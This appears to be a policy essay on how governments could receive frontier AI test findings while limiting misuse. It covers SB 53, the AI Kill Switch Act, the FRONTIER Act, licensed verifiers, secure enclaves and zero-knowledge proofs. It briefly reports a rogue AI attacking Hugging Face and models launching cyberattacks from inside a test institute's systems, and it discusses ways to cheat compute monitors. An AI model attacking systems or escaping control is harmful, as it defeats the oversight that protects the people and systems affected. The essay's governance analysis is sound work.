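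California's SB 53 mainly protects developers from public records requests. Under the law, the state does not have to release incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or companies' assessments of the risks from internal use. Officials may still send incident and whistleblower reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. The federal government could therefore learn from California about an incident that a developer had chosen not to report to it, and SB 53 does not restrict what federal officials do with that information.

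The table compares these rules with the ones in the June executive order.

| Rule | Does it restrict disclosure? | Does it restrict the government's own use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Amendment, under *Monsanto* | Where the government promised secrecy | Where the government promised exclusive use | Usually offers money afterwards, and only for a lost competitive advantage |
| Trade Secrets Act | Yes, unless another law authorises it | No | Relies on federal prosecutors |
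| Exemption 4 | It lets agencies refuse public requests | No | Can also hide favouritism |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Yes | Yes | Misses most AI test results and keeps nearly expiring |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Yes, with exceptions for other authorities | Partly, by limiting collection and requiring deletion | Does not define what is "strictly necessary" |
| SB 53 | It blocks public records requests | No | Officials may forward some reports |
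| Executive Order 14409 | It calls for restrictions | It calls for restrictions | Gives companies no rights that they can enforce |

### Challenging a secret decision

A developer may have trouble getting a court to enforce even a good rule. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and most executive orders contain similar wording. If the NSA kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue just because the agency had disobeyed the order. The developer would need to show that the NSA had broken a contract, a statute or the Constitution.

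Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. The act generally covers only final decisions, so a company might not be able to challenge a phone call asking it to delay a launch. The Export Control Reform Act, the main legal basis for the June letter to Anthropic, also exempts most decisions made under it from such challenges. A developer that receives such a letter can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot use the simpler argument that the decision was unreasonable.

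Classified evidence makes a challenge harder still. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not give Ralls a right to see the classified evidence, and it did not decide whether the president's order was justified. If the NSA acts against a model because of a classified test result, the developer might win the right to a hearing and still not know which test the model failed. A judge could examine the result in private, but might not notice a flaw in the test that the developer's engineers would spot.

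Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. They have good reasons to, since judges have less expertise than the agencies and a mistake could let a foreign spy service get a dangerous tool. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgement about what China might do with Americans' data. But Congress had passed a law aimed at that danger. The same respect is harder to justify for a private letter from one department, particularly if nobody outside that department has checked the reasoning.

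The courts have not settled how much to defer to the government in AI cases. Judge Lin looked closely at the Pentagon's reasons before ruling for Anthropic in August, while the D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Lin also had public statements and an unclassified file to work with, and a careful official could avoid leaving either.

### What Congress could require

Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress would apply disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Without that phrase, officials could avoid a new AI law by going back to export controls. The protections would also cover open-weight models.

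Conner's suggested congressional override is harder to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It must pass a bill and send it to the president, who can veto it. In 2019, President Trump vetoed Congress's attempt to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and the House failed to overturn the veto. An override would therefore be weakest against the president who had imposed the restriction.

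Congress could instead make every restriction expire after, say, 30 days unless Congress passes a law extending it. The president would then need Congress's help to keep a model off the market any longer. A divided Congress might let a justified restriction lapse, so the law could allow a judge to extend it briefly when the government shows evidence of continuing danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a bill to control dangerous AI can also expand executive power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so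 after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Lieu's office says the bill's shutdown power covers a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says it applies when a model causes such harm. The office's broader wording would give privileged information a much larger role, because outsiders can often see whether a model has done damage, but judging whether it could do so depends on predictions and perhaps on confidential tests.

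Tom's Hardware also reports that the bill applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a covered model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. At the maximum rate, a company at the threshold would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days. It would almost certainly obey first and sue later, so a right to go to court would help little unless the court had to rule within days.

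The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. That objection applies to any president, but officials may still need emergency power because a model that is attacking other companies' computers may leave no time for a hearing. The law should let them act immediately and then require them to justify the order promptly to someone outside the administration.

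### Prospects in the new Congress

Lieu said in August that Congress should pass the ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it has not become law when the new Congress convenes in January, it must be reintroduced. The same applies to the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader proposal for federal oversight of frontier AI.

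Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes hearings much more likely, but the president can still veto bills. He is more likely to sign a bill that also gives the government a clear emergency power than one that only restricts him, although its sponsors will be tempted to weaken the restrictions to win him over.

A long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may be the easiest place to add limits on how the government uses information about AI. Matishak reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and Roll Call describes bipartisan support in both houses. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants the law to ban officials from pressuring social media companies over speech. Matishak expects the committee's next leader to be Senator Maggie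 Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year renewal. Hassan could propose extending the Act's limits to AI test results and launch plans. The Anthropic dispute is a reason to reconsider Paul's demand, since a ban on threatening companies over speech could also protect AI developers.

Congressional committees don't need the president's approval to subpoena the unpublished framework and the messages about trusted partners, question the officials who approved them, or examine classified test results in closed hearings. The administration could resist, and a court fight over a subpoena can last longer than a two-year Congress. But lawmakers control the budgets of the agencies involved, which gives officials a reason to answer.

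## Designs that inform governments while limiting misuse

Legal limits apply only after officials have the information, and someone has to catch them breaking the rules. Governments and developers can also prevent misuse earlier by choosing who receives each finding and how much it reveals.

### Who should receive the findings?

The simplest arrangement is to send all the information to one intelligence agency, which already has cleared staff, secure buildings and knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing. But the agency may want to use the models for its own spying, and outsiders cannot check what it says about them. Every other recipient also has weaknesses.

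| Recipient | Misuse it makes harder | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One intelligence agency | Leaks to competitors and investors | Secret use of models or flaws for spying |
| A civilian standards body | Spying, because its testers have no hacking mission | Political appointees may silence it, and it may lack money and secure facilities |
| Several branches of government | A president hiding or inventing a finding | Partisan leaks and slower decisions |
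| Allied governments | Exaggerating a danger to hold back a company at home | Allies may help their own companies or spies |
| Third-party evaluators | Officials claiming that only they understand the evidence | Evaluators may depend on developers for fees or on officials for licences |
| The public | Secret favouritism, and threats based on hidden results | Attackers learn useful details, and developers train their models for the test |

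Sending a finding to both CAISI and the NSA protects against one rogue agency but not against a rogue president, who controls both. A congressional committee with members from both parties offers better protection. So does a foreign tester, unless the White House cuts off its access, as it briefly did with the British institute.

Findings can also be divided so that people see only the ones they need. A congressional committee can check a list of trusted partners for favouritism without seeing a working jailbreak, and the engineers who fix the jailbreak don't need the list.

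### Public methods and outside testers

Tillipman accepts that test questions, attack methods and detailed scoring rules must stay secret, but objects to letting that secrecy cover the standard itself and any way of challenging it.

Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would publish a common method for testing models, and accredited outside testers would apply it at several secure sites. The NSA would describe current threats in a classified annex but would no longer decide which models the government covers. For example, the NSA might use the annex to name a pump controller that foreign hackers are attacking, while CAISI would disclose only that the tests include industrial equipment.

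This would make it harder to exaggerate a danger. If two outside testers gave a model similar scores, an official who claimed that it was far more dangerous than they had found would have to explain the difference. It would also avoid storing every unreleased model in one place, where they would attract thieves and lobbyists. Tillipman acknowledged in June that CAISI lacked the money and legal backing for this role, and the office has since stopped publishing its research. Congress would probably have to rebuild the office before it could take on the role.

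### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would legally require a form of outside testing. According to the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

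The verifier could question staff and examine the company's systems and unredacted records. It would judge whether the company adequately controls catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only in-house. It would send a report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit the report first. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports, which would make it harder for federal officials to suppress one.

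Under the bill, verifiers could recommend repairs but could not block a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could order the developer to stop. The leading developers disagree about who should have the power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot stop a release, while Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail a test.

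An emergency order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and specify what would end the restriction. The June letter to Anthropic did neither, as far as the public knows. The bill would also bar every other official, including the president, from using a different law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid this ban by citing a lesser danger, such as ordinary espionage.

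The protections are weakest at the start of an emergency. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, and during that time courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law or to the Secretary's authority under it. A claim that the Secretary was punishing a critic might not qualify. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end before a judge could examine the evidence. The developer could get a hearing within the department and see the information behind the order, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

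Even verifiers who do their job well might miss the abuses that matter most here, private power concentration and government misuse. The bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if a model helps make a weapon, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A chief executive who used obedient AI to gather power would be overseeing it, so much of that plan would fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

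The idea of using private verifiers as intermediaries predates the bill. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a neutral private body would win companies' trust more easily than a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps developers share information with each other. In the earlier disclosure model, a neutral private body would encourage sharing by lowering q, the chance of misuse. The FRONTIER Act would lose much of this advantage because the Commerce Department and the Attorney General could demand a verifier's unredacted report and supporting material at any time. The bill limits who may read some reports that developers file directly, but it has no general rule limiting how officials may use verifiers' findings.

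Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the best methods will change. Fathom, which promotes this model and where Ball was a fellow, wants verifiers to compete. Leicht calls the bill the best idea in the current Congress. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill would focus on a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups.

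The main criticisms concern an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's audit and data-sharing requirements. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft had the best safety rules yet proposed at the federal level but would have done more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from imposing new requirements that developers report incidents, publish their safety practices or undergo outside audits. States could then have to rely on reports from the federal scheme instead of collecting their own.

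The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its introduction on 23 July, its referral to two House committees, and no further action by early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

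### What the public would see

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days, and to explain what kind of information it had removed and why. Customers, journalists and rival experts could then notice if officials restricted one company for a weakness they tolerated in another.

But the bill leaves important gaps. Only officials could challenge a redaction, and the Commerce Department would settle the dispute. The verifiers' full reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. A developer could delay its public report on a new model if it released the model confidentially for security reasons, and the bill sets no limit on the delay. If only an intelligence agency or a few trusted partners ever used a model, the public might never see a report on it.

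The government could also publish more about its own conduct, such as a quarterly log of how many releases officials had asked developers to delay, for how long, and how many proposed partners they had rejected. The log could also list which agencies had received test results. Publishing this information would not help anyone build a weapon, but it would make repeated delays for one company much harder to hide.

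### Ways to reveal less

Even a trustworthy recipient may not need to see everything. A shop selling alcohol needs to know whether a customer is old enough to buy it, but not the customer's address or exact date of birth. Structured transparency applies this idea to sensitive data by letting each side learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that even the chip's owner should not be able to look inside. A developer could use one to show that it had run a safety test, or had not trained on particular data, without handing over the model or the data. O'Gara and colleagues explain that outsiders can trust the result because the chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it.

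Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The most useful kind here is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone could prove to you that they know a safe's combination, without revealing it, by opening the safe out of your sight and bringing back a note you had locked inside. In the same way, a developer could prove that a particular model gave particular answers without revealing its weights. However, producing these proofs takes a lot of computing.

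Chips that measure how much computing a training run used could sign their records, so a regulator could trust the records without seeing the developer's code. Servers in known places can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that the people using these chips may try to cheat. A developer could tamper with the meters or divide a large training run among several data centres so that each part looked small. Ball worries instead that the government would abuse the system. He argues that compulsory monitoring on every AI chip would be a security hole at best and a tool for mass surveillance at worst. He cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American phone networks, partly through wiretapping systems that federal law requires. An enclave for a single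 agreed test is less dangerous because it does not require a permanent monitor.

### A worked example

Suppose the government wants to know whether an unreleased model is so good at hacking that defenders need time to prepare. The government has 200 secret tasks and treats a model that completes 60 or more as dangerous. The developer does not want to reveal the weights, the full results or its customers' names. The numbers are invented, but the steps use existing techniques.

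1. **Agree on the rules.** The government publishes what the test covers and what it will do if a model reaches the threshold, such as ask for four weeks to patch software. An accredited evaluator checks that every task concerns hacking, so officials cannot slip in questions about politics.
2. **Fix the inputs.** The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The government makes a fingerprint of its tasks and threshold.
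3. **Check the program.** Both sides read the test program in advance. The enclave signs a statement that it has loaded exactly that program, and only then do they send in the encrypted weights and tasks.
4. **Run the test.** The program confirms the fingerprints and gives the model the tasks on a practice network with no outside connection. The model completes 74.
5. **Release one answer.** The enclave produces a signed statement that the model with this fingerprint reached the threshold. It then erases the weights, tasks and answers.
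6. **Share the answer.** CAISI, the evaluator and a congressional committee all receive the statement at the same moment.

The government now knows that the model reached the threshold, but not that it scored 74 or which tasks it completed. Officials have no copy of the model to use for spying and no detailed scores to pass to a competitor. They also cannot tell Congress that the model failed a different test, because the committee has the signed statement.

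The test did not involve the customer list. If officials later feared that a banned company was among the early users, they could use a technique called private set intersection, which compares two lists and reveals only the names on both. The evaluator would need to check the government's list first, because an official could otherwise identify customers by adding thousands of innocent companies to it.

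If officials could repeat the test with a different threshold each time, they could work out the exact score in about eight runs, because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The developer and the government should therefore agree on the number of runs in advance.

A yes-or-no answer also hides close results. A model that completes 28 percent of such tasks on average should score about 56 out of 200, but by chance it would score 60 or more over a quarter of the time. Reporting three bands, such as "clearly below", "close" and "clearly above", would reveal slightly more but reduce the risk of overreacting to chance.

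A developer could also test one model and release another. It could prevent suspicion by showing that the released model has the same fingerprint as the tested one, but Ball notes that companies change their models' weights almost weekly. Retesting after every small fix would be impractical, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write a rule on this.

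The enclave can prove that the test ran correctly, but not that the model performed as well as it could. Skilled testers also learn a lot by trying new attacks and following up on surprises, which a fixed set of tasks does not allow. Officials could use a private test to identify which models need that closer attention, and only a few people would then need full access.

### What developers already use

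Some of these methods are already routine. Government testers can query a model over the internet without holding its weights. METR studied Anthropic's confidential data and gave the public an independent judgement without releasing the data.

Companies use enclaves mostly to protect customers. Google, for example, runs some of its Gemini models inside protected hardware so its staff cannot read users' requests. In the clearest public example for government testing, the nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the British institute, using GPT-2, a small and very old model, as a stand-in. Large models are harder to seal off because they need many chips working together. When O'Gara and colleagues wrote, Nvidia's leading chip could encrypt traffic for a single-chip enclave but probably needed extra hardware to protect several chips. Nvidia has since added that protection to newer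 chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs are less developed. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one passage correctly. At that speed, proving the answers to 600 questions would take about six days, and frontier models are much larger. The proposals for chips that report on training runs came from a research workshop in August 2024 and still had many unsolved problems, especially tampering.

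### A determined president

A president who wants to abuse the system could start with the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who licenses them is appointed by the Commerce Secretary and must revoke a licence if, for example, new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. The official could easily stretch that reason to punish a verifier for an inconvenient report. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but does not mention independence from the government. An annual review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, does not cover it either. Congress could require verifiers to be independent of the government and let them keep working until a court has approved the revocation.

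Technical protections have a similar limit. Officials cannot copy weights they never received, but they may be able to order the developer to hand them over. Enclaves therefore protect much better against leaks and opportunistic officials than against a president willing to use emergency powers. Leicht admits that his proposals for dividing power are not "government-proof" in the worst case, but he thinks they are still worthwhile because many officials would rather not be responsible for every new AI risk.

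### Evaluators who depend on their clients

Developers could capture the verifiers too. Each developer would choose its own verifier, and one known for being strict might lose business. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage investments. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and would revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to notice that a developer's models were too dangerous. But it would protect verifiers from most lawsuits after a disaster, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

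An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could set up a similar system for AI evaluators, with developers paying into a common fund. However, a government that controlled the fund or the assignments could use them to reward friendly evaluators, so an independent board should run both.

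### Emergencies

When a model is already attacking someone's computers, investigators need more than a yes-or-no answer. They may need access to the logs, the staff and the model itself within hours. The rules could allow full access if two officials from different institutions approve it, Congress is notified automatically, and the access ends on a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to send Congress any emergency order within three days, and allows the department to demand a new assessment after an incident.

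Leicht also points to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It can compel people to produce evidence but cannot regulate airlines. An AI investigator with the same limits could find out what went wrong without being able to threaten the developer's next release. It would still need to warn the officials who can act, so this design would reduce the danger of coercion but not remove it.

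### Leaks

Every extra recipient is another person or computer system that can leak. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, and the chances are independent, the yearly risk of at least one leak is 2 percent with one recipient, about 10 percent with five and 33 percent with twenty. Extra testing sites can also create dangers other than leaks. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test systems.

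But more recipients also make abuse harder to hide. If each recipient independently has a 40 percent chance of exposing a fabricated finding, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of three will expose it.

The best compromise is to share brief conclusions widely while restricting dangerous details to very few people. If a committee member leaked the signed statement from the worked example, the developer might get some bad publicity, but nobody would learn how to steal the model or break into a hospital's computers. Only the few testers and engineers who need the working attacks should have access to them, and logging everyone who opens them would help investigators trace a leak.
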